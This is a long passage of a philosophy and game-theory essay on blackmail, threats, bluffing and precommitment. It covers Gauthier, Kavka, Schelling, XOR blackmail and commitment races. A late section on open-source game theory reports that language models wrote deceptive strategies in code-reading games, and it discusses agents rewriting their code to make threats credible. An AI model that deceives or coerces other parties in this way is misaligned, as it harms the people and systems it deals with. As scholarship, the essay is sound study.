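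*extortion and trade negotiations* considers a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them back at a high price. This looks like blackmail, but it is less clear if the couple happened to be in the background of another picture and he is charging for the trouble of suppressing it. The rule distinguishes these cases without a baseline. A policy of refusing to pay would have stopped him if he took the picture only because he expected the couple to pay, but not if he had good reason to publish it anyway.

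The rule "refuse threats" gives no guidance if a threat is defined as a demand that people do better to be known to refuse, and an offer as one that they do better to be known to accept. This definition separates blackmail from ordinary trade, since a responsive blackmailer leaves refusers alone, while a baker doesn't bake for people who never buy bread. But it makes the rule true by definition, and the target still has to estimate r and s to find out whether she has received a threat.

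### A tax demand and a strike

Suppose the tax office demands $1,000, and anyone who refuses has to pay $5,000. Prosecuting one evader may cost more than it brings in, so this is a threat by Gauthier's test. The demand also makes the taxpayer worse off than if the office had left her alone. But if she owes the tax and the penalty is fair, she is getting no less than she is entitled to. Theorists who think coercion must be wrongful would say the demand is no more coercive than an employer telling staff to do their jobs or be fired. Others, according to Kiener, think even a legitimate threat can coerce, as when a police officer tells someone to drop a gun or be shot.

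The rule gives an answer without settling any of this. Refusing is better only if s is more than four times r. Because the tax office demands payment from everyone, partly so that others will pay, any one person's policy has almost no effect on what it does. She should therefore pay. She should also pay a gang that collects protection money just as regularly, if it demands the same amounts and her refusing wouldn't discourage it.

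The rule can also tell her to refuse a just claim. Suppose she owes a shopkeeper $100, and a lawsuit would cost her $1,000 and cost him more than he is owed. He pursues only the customers he expects to pay. If she cares only about money, her calculation is the same as in the blackmail case. The shopkeeper can best protect himself by predicting whether customers will pay before he gives them credit. She is then in the hitchhiker's position, because a policy of not paying would keep her from getting credit.

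Schelling's union wanted a rise that would cost the firm 10, and threatened a strike that would cost it 50. A strike harms the firm compared with an ordinary month of work, so the union's demand is a threat. But if the workers' contract has expired and they owe the firm nothing, they are more like the merchant who raises his prices, and the same demand could be an offer.

The firm's best policy again depends on how the union would respond to it. Some unions call strikes only against firms they expect to give in, while others call them regardless. The firm should refuse if it is more than four times as likely to face the first kind as the second. Workers who would leave at the old wage because they have better jobs to go to belong with the second kind, since a reputation for never raising wages won't keep them. By refusing, the firm may lose people it would gladly have paid more.

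### A letter about termites

In the XOR blackmail problem, a letter looks like a threat, but paying does nothing to prevent the harm. ("XOR" means "exactly one of the two".) Yudkowsky and Soares, who credit the problem to a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, then sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or she will pay on receiving the letter.

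| Her policy | House is sound | House has termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | Letter comes; she loses $1,000 | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | No letter; she loses nothing | Letter comes; she loses $1,000,000 |

A follower of EDT pays because, given that she has the letter, paying would be conclusive evidence that her house is sound, and refusing that it has termites. The predictor can therefore make money by finding followers of EDT with sound houses and writing to them. A follower of CDT refuses because paying has no effect on whether her house has termites.

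The rule also requires her to refuse. If the chance of termites is 1%, a policy of paying has an expected cost of $10,990 and a policy of refusing has an expected cost of $10,000. This holds even if she scores policies evidentially, as long as her policy is not evidence about the house before any letter comes. Unlike in the $100 case, she doesn't need to know how many threateners are responsive. Her policy affects when she gets letters, but not whether the house has termites.

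In the LessWrong entry *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to calling this blackmail, since it isn't what people normally mean by the word. The predictor didn't put the termites there and can't remove them. Someone who would refuse to pay gets the letter only if the house is infested, so for them it is a free warning to call an exterminator.

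## Carrying out one's own threats

The woman who received the $100 demand was certain that the blackmailer would publish her secret if she refused. But once she refuses, publishing would bring him no money and some risk, so a forward-looking blackmailer would not do it. He can frighten her only if she believes he would publish anyway. A blackmailer who follows the hypothetical precommitment rule may be more convincing, because the reasoning that leads the traveller to pay her driver can also lead him to carry out a threat that has failed.

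In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, Finkelstein (1999) describes a threat that would harm the person making it if she carried it out. Abigail wants a job that Burt is thinking of applying for. She threatens that if he applies, she will tell his wife he is having an affair. Abigail is the woman he is having the affair with, and she has her own reasons for keeping it secret.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Abigail gains 10 if Burt doesn't apply and loses 100 if she tells his wife. If she makes no threat, he will certainly apply, and she gets 0. A threat she means works 95% of the time, but he can tell when she is bluffing, so a bluff also gets her 0. A policy of threatening him and following through if necessary is therefore worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 ex ante. Under the rule, she should threaten Burt and, if he applies anyway, tell his wife, even though by then Abigail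 loses 100 and gains nothing by telling her.

The policy is worth having only if the threat works more than about 91% of the time. It also depends on what Burt would have done without a threat. Finkelstein reports a formula from Gauthier's early work that allows for this. In slightly simplified notation, a threat is rational if

p × u(act and retaliation) + (1 − p) × u(no act) > q × u(act alone) + (1 − q) × u(no act)

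Here p is the chance that the other person does the unwanted act despite the threat, q is the chance that he does it if nobody threatens him, and u is the threatener's utility. In Abigail's case, the left side is 4.5. If there was only a 50% chance that Burt would have applied without a threat, the right side is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she should not make the threat.

The rule can even require Abigail to carry out a threat she never made. Suppose Burt knows her well and works out how she would react before he decides whether to apply. A policy of telling his wife might then deter him as effectively as a spoken threat, and it would have the same score. If he applied anyway, she should tell his wife, even though she never warned him. But if he gives no thought to her reaction, the policy would not deter him and she should say nothing.

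### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

Philosophers discussed the same problem with much higher stakes during the Cold War. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a nation whose leaders believe that only a real intention to retaliate will protect it from nuclear attack, because they expect the enemy to detect a bluff. The intention is very likely to deter an attack, and the threatened harm is at most about as great as the harm they hope to prevent. But the leaders also know that if the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race, so they would have conclusive moral reasons not to do it. Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation and derives three paradoxes from it.

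The first is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. People ordinarily think it is wrong to intend to do wrong, even conditionally. A man who resolves to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again isn't excused just because the neighbour keeps quiet. Kavka thinks deterrent intentions are unusual because they have important effects apart from those of the intended acts. If such an intention works, the occasion for carrying it out never comes, and the person who forms it may strongly hope that it never does.

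The second paradox is that a rational and morally good person can't form this intention, even though forming it would be right. She would have to be disposed to act against what she regards as conclusive reasons. She can pledge to retaliate, but Kavka thinks this is only trying to form the intention. He describes the good person as a "captive in the prison of his own virtue", unable to form an intention that a vengeful person could form easily.

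Third, it follows that a good person may be right to corrupt herself, for example by undergoing a re-education programme that leaves her caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka compares three people in this position. One refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen, another succeeds and prevents it, and the third sincerely tries but fails. Kavka suggests that we are inclined to most admire the one who tries and fails.

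A leader who follows the precommitment rule and wants only to minimise harm can intend to retaliate without corrupting herself, because she thinks she would have good reason to do it. But she avoids the second and third paradoxes only by accepting that it would be right to kill millions of people when their deaths could no longer protect anyone.

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, prefers Kavka's conclusion. He thinks it can be right to form the intention to retaliate and wrong to carry it out, and that this is consistent because they are different acts at different times. He grants that it is harder to judge a person who forms the intention and is ready to act on it. The officers in the missile fields would be protecting their country in the best way possible, and would also be ready to commit a massacre. Lewis calls such a person a strange mixture of good and evil,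 and sees no need for an overall verdict.

Lewis also doubts that real nuclear deterrence is paradoxical. After an attack, a president would not know how much of the country was left, or whether a counterattack might disarm the enemy or stop the war. Retaliation might therefore serve a purpose. Lewis thinks that an intention to retaliate only if it was right to do so would be enough to deter any enemy. If he is correct, a forward-looking leader can deter attacks without the rule. Abigail's case is purer, because she knows that telling Burt's wife will gain her nothing.

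### Gauthier's first answer

Gauthier argued in 1984 that retaliating could be rational. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) reconstructs his argument using the case of a leader who wants as little harm as possible to come to anyone. Intending to retaliate is likely to minimise harm, so the intention is rational. Since nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational, retaliating must be rational too, even though it would only add to the harm. On this view, an act is rational because the intention behind it was, provided that nothing has changed except that the attack has come, which the agent allowed for from the start.

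The argument can also start from the act. If retaliating is irrational because it only adds harm, and nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, then nobody can rationally intend to retaliate, however useful the intention would be. Gauthier therefore needs a reason to start from the intention instead. He points out that people who choose the most beneficial disposition and then act on it can deter attacks, while people who judge each act separately cannot.

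According to MacIntosh, the philosopher Mark Vorobej showed that this isn't enough. Before an attack, the most beneficial disposition is to retaliate, but afterward it is more beneficial to be disposed not to. Someone who acts on the most beneficial disposition should therefore change hers once the missiles have landed. The enemy can foresee this, so her original disposition won't deter him. Gauthier could reply that it is better to be the kind of person who sticks to her dispositions, but after the attack that is no longer the most beneficial kind of person to be.

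MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, calls this the reversion problem and argues that it also affects promises. Once a neighbour has helped you with your harvest, the most beneficial intention you can form is to give no help in return.

Meacham's version of the precommitment rule doesn't have this problem, because its vantage point stays fixed and an attack doesn't change any policy's score. But the leader still needs a reason to keep judging from that vantage point, and Vorobej's objection shows that the benefits of having a disposition don't give her one once they are gone. Brams and Kilgour think Gauthier's calculations make sense only if real precommitments ensure that the threats will be carried out, whereas the rule requires her to retaliate without any.

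### Why assurances pass and threats fail

By 1994, when he published *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier no longer thought that a farmer could rationally carry out an ordinary threat, such as the threat to let a shared lane fall into disrepair if his neighbour stopped helping to maintain it. He still thought that a rational farmer would return his neighbour's help with the harvest, even if the farmer was about to retire to Florida and had no reputation to protect.

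The difference comes from his test that keeping a commitment must not leave the agent worse off than never having made it. Suppose that harvesting alone and maintaining the lane alone are each worth 5 to the farmer, and that sharing either job is worth 8. Taking the neighbour's help with the harvest and giving none back is worth 10, and having no usable lane is worth nothing. (Gauthier gives only the order of preference.)

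| What has happened | No commitment made | Commitment kept | Commitment broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| He promised to help with the harvest, and the neighbour has helped him | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| He threatened to abandon the lane, and the neighbour has stopped contributing | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In both cases the farmer would now do better by breaking his commitment. But keeping his promise about the harvest leaves him 3 better off than if he hadn't made it, whereas carrying out the threat leaves him 5 worse off. He has to keep the promise only if it has worked, but he has to carry out the threat only if it has failed. If the threat had worked, he would have had his 8 without having to do anything more.

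Ordinary threats fail the test because carrying one out leaves the threatener worse off than putting up with what he wanted to prevent. A rational farmer who understands this can't sincerely intend to abandon the lane, so he can't sincerely threaten to. Gauthier, who had defended deterrence more than once, admitted that this result was somewhat embarrassing for him, though he wasn't altogether unhappy about it.

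His argument for the test is that once a threat has failed, the threatener knows that threatening his neighbour was not to his advantage, however reasonable it was to expect success. If he carries out the threat anyway, he is disregarding what he has learned. He learns nothing like this when he makes a promise and it brings his neighbour's help.

A follower of the precommitment rule can answer that Abigail knew her threat had a one-in-twenty chance of failing. Its failure doesn't show that she was wrong about the odds, just as losing a bet doesn't show that it was a bad bet. MacIntosh says that a person who reasons as Gauthier did in 1984 would refuse to follow through only if she discovered that her threat could never have made the unwanted act less likely. Given the same facts, the two sides disagree about whether a gamble that was worth taking still gives her a reason to act after she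 has lost it.

The test also rules out some promises. In one case, an exchange of help has only an 80% chance of going well for the farmer. He can't sincerely make an unconditional promise to help his neighbour, because he would break his word if he was unlucky. He could promise to help only if he is lucky, but she would turn him down. She gets 9 if she doesn't help him, 10 if they help each other, and 0 if only she helps, so with a conditional promise she can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 from helping, which is less than 9. An unconditional promise would have given her 10, so the test leaves both of them worse off.

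Finkelstein concludes that the important division is between commitments with sure payoffs and those with risky ones, rather than between promises and threats. She compares issuing a threat to buying a lottery ticket, in which the prize is successful deterrence and the buyer takes on the risk of having to follow through. The farmer's risky promise is the same kind of gamble. He and Abigail each made a commitment that was worth making on average. If they are unlucky, each has to choose between breaking it and ending up worse off than if they had never made it.

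### Policies of threatening

Gauthier tried to recover some of these benefits by considering policies instead of single threats. In his example, a firm has a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. When one of its threats fails, its officers should ask whether retaliating leaves the firm worse off than if it had never adopted the policy. This test is much easier to pass.

With Abigail's figures, the firm gains 10 from each threat that succeeds and loses 100 from each that fails. If a threat fails after more than ten successes, the firm can retaliate and still be ahead. Gauthier also lets the officers count the benefits they expect in future. If their very first threat fails, they would have to expect at least 23 more occasions for threats, worth 4.5 each on average, to offset the loss from retaliating.

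Finkelstein reports that Gauthier later gave up this appeal to policies because of an objection by the philosopher Joe Mintoff. If the first threat fails, the policy has brought no benefits yet and nothing guarantees that it ever will, so an agent who foresees this can't justify adopting it. In Finkelstein's brief summary, the objection seems to require a guarantee, although Gauthier's test depended only on what the agent could reasonably expect. The objection is stronger against someone who will make only a few threats, because she may never have the chance to recover her losses.

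Even in 1994, Gauthier did not think that a policy could justify what he called apocalyptic threats, which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried them out. Such a threat can have a high expected value. For example, a threat that gains 10 if it works, loses 1,000,000 if it fails, and fails once in a million times is worth about 9, twice as much as Abigail's. But a policy would need 100,000 successes to make up for one failure. Gauthier thought that the loss from carrying out an apocalyptic threat would outweigh everything the agent had gained or could hope to gain from her policy, so she could not rationally carry it out. It follows that she can't sincerely make such a threat, or adopt a policy that requires her to.

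Under the precommitment rule, the agent should make the threat and, if it fails, carry it out. This is as hard to accept as the rule's implication that she should take the box with the live bomb. In both cases, she knowingly brings disaster on herself because the disaster was once very unlikely. Gauthier acknowledged that his view has a drawback here too. An agent who could be saved from serious misfortune only by a sincere apocalyptic threat would be unable to make it.

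### The two tests compared

The precommitment rule and Gauthier's 1994 test agree about some commitments and disagree about others.

| Situation | Best policy ex ante | No worse than no commitment ex post |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour has helped, and returning the help still leaves the farmer ahead | Help | Help |
| The farmer's risky promise has turned out badly | Help | Don't help |
| Abigail's single threat has failed | Tell Burt's wife | Don't tell her |
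| One threat has failed under a policy that has paid off overall | Carry it out | Carry it out |
| An apocalyptic threat has failed | Carry it out | Don't carry it out |
| What the test gives up | Protection from known, pointless losses | Commitments that are worth making but may turn out badly |

MacIntosh argues that the ex post test protects people from unlikely disasters by exposing them to much more likely ones. In his version of the nuclear case, a leader who can't sincerely threaten to retaliate will be attacked. He also questions why Gauthier finds it easier to imagine a rational person keeping a costly promise than carrying out a failed threat, since in both cases she knowingly turns down something better. The person who keeps the promise can console herself that she is still ahead. MacIntosh finds the intuitions on each side hard to weigh, so he looks for a contradiction instead.

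MacIntosh argues that a leader who can't directly form the intention to retaliate could have someone brainwash her into wanting revenge. She would be worse off without the brainwashing, so Gauthier's account seems to recommend it. But the account also forbids the intention that the brainwashing would produce, so MacIntosh thinks it forbids the brainwashing too. Lewis's way of separating the two acts suggests a reply. One can recommend the brainwashing and still call what it produces irrational, just as one can recommend taking a pill without approving of everything people do under its influence.

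MacIntosh's solution is that a rational leader would change her desires so that she wanted to retaliate against any attacker. If an attack came, retaliating would then be the best act by her new desires. On this view, rationality requires the self-corruption that Kavka describes. The proposal also resembles Schwarz's suggestion about the person too proud to pay a blackmailer, since the leader and the proud person would both carry out a harmful policy because they wanted to. Lewis considers a similar idea and thinks that such an act would be rational only in a minimal sense if the new desire didn't fit with the agent's other desires. The proposal doesn't help a leader who never changed her desires and now has to decide whether to retaliate, as the precommitment rule would still require.

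### Threats and exploitation

If it is rational to make and carry out threats, the people best placed to threaten others will benefit most. Suppose a strong castaway beats a weaker one to make him catch fish for both of them. He then offers to stop the beatings if the weaker man will work willingly. Both would be better off, so if they bargain from their present situation, the strong man profits from his violence. He would also have had a reason to start the beatings, because they improved his bargaining position. The objection applies to Gauthier's wider theory, which derives morality from the terms self-interested people would agree on.

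Gauthier replies in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement* that rational people will refuse to cooperate on such terms. They will bargain only from a starting point at which nobody has improved his own situation by worsening someone else's. He calls this the Lockean proviso. The weaker castaway should therefore hold out for what he could have got if the beatings had never happened.

Gauthier gives two reasons why threats should have no influence on the bargain. The first is that the threatener would gain nothing by carrying out his threat if the talks failed. This fits Gauthier's views of 1994, but it is odd if people can commit themselves to acts against their interests, as he had argued in defence of deterrence. The second is that both sides can expect to do better bargaining without threats than with them. That is plausible for two people of similar strength, but the strong castaway has little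 to fear from the weaker one. If he can commit himself to refusing any terms but his own, it is not clear why he should give way to the weaker man's commitment to hold out.

Gauthier concedes that when one side has much better technology, the weaker side may have to accept terms that violate the proviso. The proviso also protects people only from those who hope to cooperate with them. If the weaker castaway can't fish or do anything else useful, the proviso gives the stronger one no reason to leave him alone.

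The precommitment rule has no proviso. If the strong castaway cares only about himself, under the rule he should make whatever threats have the highest expected value and carry them out when they fail. His victim's best protection is to be someone who won't give in. In 1994, Gauthier suggested that threats might never be rational in a world of fully rational people, since the rational response to a threatener may be a policy of resisting threats.

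## Bluffs

Abigail had to mean her threat because Burt could always tell when she was bluffing. If he were as easy to fool as most people, she could threaten to tell his wife about the affair, hope he didn't apply for the job, and say nothing if he did.

A bluff is a threat or claim of commitment that its maker does not intend to carry out. A sincere threat expresses a real intention to do harm if the other person refuses. Gauthier also distinguishes threats issued as commitments from those issued only as bluffs. Someone who means a threat and later loses her nerve has not bluffed. A threat can also be partly random, as when the threatener intends to roll a die and do the harm only on a six. She is sincere about this if she would act on the result.

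### Whether to mean it

Suppose Burt sees through a bluff with chance d, and a bluff he doesn't see through works as well as a sincere threat. Abigail's sincere threat, with a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, was worth 4.5. She loses nothing if a bluff fails, so bluffing is worth (1 − d) × 0.95 × 10, or 9.5(1 − d). That is more than the sincere threat was worth if d is below about 0.53.

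The hypothetical precommitment rule does not rank policies by honesty. If Burt catches fewer than half of all bluffs, "Threaten Burt, but never tell his wife" scores higher than a sincere threat, so Abigail should bluff and keep quiet if the bluff fails. With these figures, she should make a sincere threat, and carry it out if it fails, only against someone who reads intentions fairly well.

The threshold of 0.53 depends on how often sincere threats fail. By bluffing, Abigail avoids an expected loss of 5 from having to carry out her threat. If sincere threats worked 99% of the time, that loss would be only 1, and bluffing would be better only if d were below about 0.10. The threshold is the same for the apocalyptic threat, which fails once in a million times and then brings a loss of 1,000,000, because its expected loss is also 1. Under the rule, someone whose bluffs fool people only four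 times in five should still make that threat sincerely. If Abigail would also lose 10 whenever Burt caught her bluffing, her original threshold would fall from 0.53 to about 0.26.

Burt might also detect her bluff by reasoning. If he knows that she follows the rule and that he is a poor judge of sincerity, he can work out that her best policy is to bluff. He will then ignore her, however well she acts. So d has to cover everything that could give her away, including what he knows about her principles.

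In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes several ways to bluff. A threatener can pretend that carrying out the threat would do her little harm, or that she mistakenly believes it would. She can also pretend to be so vengeful that she doesn't care, though Schelling suspects that this works best for people who really are vengeful.

Gauthier grants that an insincere assurance sometimes benefits the speaker. He limits his argument to cases where the listener is a good judge of sincerity and the speaker is a poor deceiver, and he thinks such cases are common enough to matter. The argument for keeping hypothetical commitments to ordinary people depends on the same assumption.

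### Answering a threat that may be a bluff

The woman with the $1,000 secret was certain that her blackmailer would publish it if she refused to pay him $100. If she thinks instead that he would publish with probability q, refusing costs her $1,000 × q on average. A forward-looking target pays if q is above 10%. Bluffers can therefore make money because other blackmailers are sincere. If she can't tell the two kinds apart, she will pay everyone as long as there are fewer than nine bluffers for each sincere blackmailer.

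Someone who follows the rule also has to consider how her policy affects who writes to her. If no one bluffs, she should refuse when s, the chance of meeting a responsive blackmailer, is more than nine times r, the chance of meeting an unresponsive one. To include bluffers, let r be the chance of meeting an unresponsive blackmailer who would really publish, and let b be the chance of meeting a bluffer who writes to everyone. A policy of paying then costs 100(r + s + b), and a policy of refusing still costs 1,000r, so she should refuse if s + b is more than 9r.

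With r at 5%, s at 20% and no such bluffers, she should have a policy of paying. If b is 30%, paying costs $55 on average and refusing costs $50, so she should refuse. If she has a policy of refusing and responsive blackmailers never misjudge her, any letter she gets comes from someone unresponsive, and there is a 5 in 35 chance, or about 14%, that he means it. A forward-looking agent holding the same letter would pay, because 14% is above the 10% threshold.

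She doesn't need to know whether a responsive blackmailer is bluffing. Neither a bluff nor a real threat would get him any money from her, so he has no reason to write. If she paid only those who convinced her they were serious, a blackmailer could spend $50 on a contract that forced him to publish if she refused, show it to her, and still come out $50 ahead. Being good at spotting bluffs can therefore make her a more attractive target for people who aren't bluffing. Refusing everyone avoids this, but costs her an extra $900 whenever an unresponsive blackmailer isn't bluffing.

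She could also bluff, announcing that she never pays and then paying if a letter comes. If responsive blackmailers see through this with chance d, her expected cost is 100(r + ds). With r at 1% and s at 20%, bluffing costs less than the $10 cost of really refusing as long as d is below 0.45. Schelling mentions targets who pretend to be too obstinate to heed a threat, or unable to understand it. He thinks real obstinacy may work better because it is more convincing, but if it fails to deter the threatener, both sides lose. Whether the obstinacy or incomprehension is real or pretended, the target has to show it before the threatener commits himself.

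### Threats carried out at random

A forward-looking target pays whenever the chance of publication is above 10%, so a blackmailer could commit himself to an 11% chance instead of certain publication. Schelling gives a general formula for the minimum chance. If the target's payoff is 0 when she complies, 1 when she refuses and nothing happens, and −X when she refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the chance of his carrying it out must be more than 1/(1 + X). Compared with paying, the woman gains $100 if she refuses and he does nothing, and loses $900 if she refuses and he publishes. X is therefore 9, and the chance must be more than 10%.

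The blackmailer gains by scaling his threat down only if he might have to carry it out. He might have to, because he may misjudge what his target wants, fail to make himself understood, or find that she has already committed herself to refusing. Suppose that 5% of targets refuse whatever he threatens, and that publishing would expose him to a prosecution as bad for him as losing $3,000.

| Blackmailer's policy | Expected value |
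|---|---|
| Always publish after a refusal | 0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × $3,000 = −$55 |
| Publish after 11% of refusals | 0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × 0.11 × $3,000 = $78.50 |
| Bluff, with chance d that the target sees through it | (1 − d) × 0.95 × $100 = $95 × (1 − d) |

A blackmailer who must choose between certain publication and a bluff should bluff or make no threat. If he can also randomise, bluffing is better only if d is below about 0.17. The risk of failure therefore gives him a reason to randomise, and having that option weakens the case for bluffing.

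Schelling points out that this calculation treats the failure rate as independent of the size of the threat. If targets differ, smaller threats will deter fewer of them. A woman whose secret would cost her only $500, for example, would ignore any chance of publication below 20%.

A threat barely strong enough to make a forward-looking target pay is weak against someone who follows the rule. If unresponsive blackmailers publish after only 11% of refusals, refusing one of them costs $110 on average, $10 more than paying. Leaving bluffers aside, she should then refuse if s is more than a tenth of r, rather than only if it is more than nine times r.

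A random threat still has to be credible. A blackmailer who rolls the number for publishing gains no more by publishing than one who threatened to do so for certain. Schelling warns that a person who says he *may* act usually admits that he is still free to decide. He makes an exception for "the threat that leaves something to chance", where the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control. In his example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor and says he will kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker doesn't have to believe that the driver would choose to crash, because at that speed they may crash anyway. But the driver runs the same risk, and has to run it before the hitchhiker has had time to comply. Schelling had nuclear crises in mind, in which a false alarm or someone's panic could start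 a war that neither government had chosen.

A follower of the rule wouldn't need the speeding car. If publishing on a certain roll of the die was part of her best policy, she should publish when that number comes up. But other people may find it hard to tell her from a bluffer, since she too usually does nothing after a refusal. Suppose a target thinks a blackmailer is equally likely to be a bluffer or an 11% threatener. If the target refuses and nothing happens, the chance that the blackmailer was bluffing rises only from 50% to about 53%.

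### Believing in a commitment that nobody made

Unlike Schelling's house buyer, someone who follows the rule has no bet or contract to show. She can say that she is the kind of person who would have committed herself, but a bluffer would say the same. Suppose twenty blackmailers claim to follow the rule and only one really does. The chance that any one of them will publish if refused is then 5%, and a forward-looking target refuses to pay. If one in five really follows the rule, the target pays every blackmailer who claims to.

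The claim can be false even when the speaker believes it. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo recalls resolving to be updateless from the moment he learned of the idea. He was later glad that he had been unable to commit to anything.

*The Blackmail Equation* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a model of blackmail that Armstrong credits to Yudkowsky. A baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she pays him. Each would lose 100 if he revealed it, and the payment would move 10 from her to him. The baron considers four tactics: always telling, never telling, telling only if she pays, and telling only if she doesn't. He assumes that she will correctly predict his choice. Only the last tactic makes her pay, so he adopts it. Since she pays, he never has to carry out the threat, and Armstrong observes that it wouldn't matter if the baron had also threatened to boil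 himself in tar.

One of Armstrong's conditions is that the countess finds the baron's precommitment plausible. A commenter objected that this assumes away almost all of the difficulty, because it is extremely hard to commit credibly to something one would clearly rather not do. But by these figures, paying is a tenth as bad for her as exposure, so she again needs to think it only 10% likely that he has precommitted.

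A commenter called FAWS proposed that the countess could already have committed herself to acting on whatever precommitment would seem most beneficial in retrospect, which is close to the hypothetical precommitment rule. Another commenter replied that an agent's source code already determines what it will do, so "making" a precommitment can only mean signalling one's existing strategy to others. FAWS answered that precommitting had "absolutely nothing to do with signaling" and meant deciding not to change one's mind later, in a way one would stick to. Someone considering a drastic plan might lose his nerve if the occasion came too soon, yet go through with it five minutes later because by then he had committed himself.

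FAWS's critic raised counterfactual mugging, where the victim has no chance to decide in advance. If she pays, it must be because of how she chooses in general, so the critic thought it made little difference whether she had ever explicitly decided. FAWS claimed to have been committed to paying Omega before reading about the case, as a result of thinking about time travel some years earlier. A third participant defended the distinction between making a precommitment and signalling it, adding that someone who fails to signal a precommitment is just unlucky.

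FAWS seems right to distinguish what someone will do from what others believe she will do. But the rule depends on a connection between them, since if Abigail never bound herself to a threat, she should carry it out only if Burt had some evidence that she would. Her manner or past conduct might provide that evidence. Past conduct is ambiguous, though, because a forward-looking person who expects to make more threats will also carry some out to protect her reputation.

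Economists have studied how good such evidence must be when the commitment is a real act. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears if the other player's view of the move is even slightly unreliable. If neither player randomises, the second player already knows in equilibrium what the first will do, so she treats any contrary sign as an error. The first player then can't influence her by acting differently. Similarly, if Burt is sure that Abigail is bluffing, he will dismiss any sign that she means it, so she gains nothing by meaning it.

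Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out randomised strategies. Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in randomised strategies where the first player keeps nearly all the advantage if errors are rare. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a similar game that differed in the quality of the second player's information, and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

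The effort of observing a move can matter as much as errors in observing it. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Várdy (2013) show that in many standard games, if the second player has to give up even a little of her payoff to see the first player's move, the outcome is the same as if she couldn't see it. They also find that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational. These results suggest that a commitment that was never actually made, which is harder to observe than a real act, would be worth little between players who are sure how the other will choose. Burt has more reason to look for signs of sincerity if he is unsure what kind of person Abigail is.

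### Opponents who can look inside

Kokotajlo considers agents who never meet but bargain by working out what the others would do. He writes that "bluffing is impossible" because the others can observe an agent's thoughts and base their decisions on them. He also expects that artificial agents can make themselves credible more easily than people can, since someone can alter their code to commit them to a course of action.

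Open-source game theory studies programs that read one another's code before they act. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that programs can be transparent to one another in a way that humans cannot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) describes DupocBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Assuming that the proof system proves only true statements, no program can bluff DupocBot into cooperating. But DupocBot may also refuse to cooperate with a program that would have cooperated, because the proof would be too long.

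Duclaux and colleagues also model cases between full transparency and none. Each program receives a probability for every program its opponent might be. With full transparency, these probabilities identify the actual program. If there is no transparency, they don't depend on which program the opponent is, and the players are back in the ordinary game. For Abigail and Burt, the chance d of catching a bluff plays a role similar to the degree of transparency.

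Readable code doesn't rule out deception in practice, because an opponent who can read a program may still fail to see what it will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models submitted programs to play such games, and some of their strategies were deceptive.

An agent might also change its code before showing it. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one participant pointed out that the baron could rewrite himself as someone who would reveal the affair, and even destroy every copy of the original. He could then show the countess his code honestly, because it would be the code he was running. The participant thought that a wise countess would refuse to pay a baron who had done this, and that the baron would foresee her refusal and so leave his code alone.

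Being able to inspect a threatener can help or hurt the target. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Kovarik and colleagues on agents who can give up some payoff to simulate one another. Simulation can help them cooperate if distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible. If Burt could read Abigail's mind, she could no longer bluff him, but he would also know when her threat was real. If he couldn't tell, and knew that she would then do better to bluff, he could ignore her threat and apply for the job.

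## When both sides follow the rule

A target who follows the hypothetical precommitment rule refuses to give in because a responsive threatener who foresaw her refusal would have left her alone. But the threatener may follow the rule too, and do what he would have bound himself to do before she settled on her policy. That may be to threaten her whatever her policy is.

Suppose the woman with the $1,000 secret faces a blackmailer for whom publishing it would cost $500. He can be responsive or stubborn. A stubborn blackmailer demands his $100 in any case and publishes if she refuses. She can refuse all blackmailers or pay only stubborn ones. Each can tell what the other's policy is.

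| | She refuses everyone | She pays only stubborn blackmailers |
|---|---|---|
| He is responsive | No letter | No letter |
| He is stubborn | He loses $500, she loses $1,000 | He gains $100, she loses $100 |

If the blackmailer settles on a policy first and his target adapts to it, he will choose to punish any refusal, and she will pay because she would rather lose $100 than $1,000. If she settles on her policy first and he adapts, she will choose to refuse every demand, and he won't send one because he could only lose $500. Each would therefore have wanted to commit before the other. If both now act as if they had, he sends his demand, she refuses, and he publishes.

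If both sides had made real commitments, they could check whose came first. But they are only acting as if they had committed, so there are no dates to compare, and the rule alone doesn't determine whose commitment takes priority.

Meacham's formula does give each of them an answer, which depends on what they initially believed about each other. The blackmailer should be stubborn if he was more than 83% sure that she would adapt to him, since he gains $100 if he is right and loses $500 if he is wrong. She should refuse everyone if she was more than 90% sure that he would adapt to her. This is the earlier condition that responsive threateners be more than nine times as common as unresponsive ones. If he was 90% sure and she was 95% sure, he is stubborn, she refuses, and both get their worst outcome even though they followed the rule correctly.

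### Chicken

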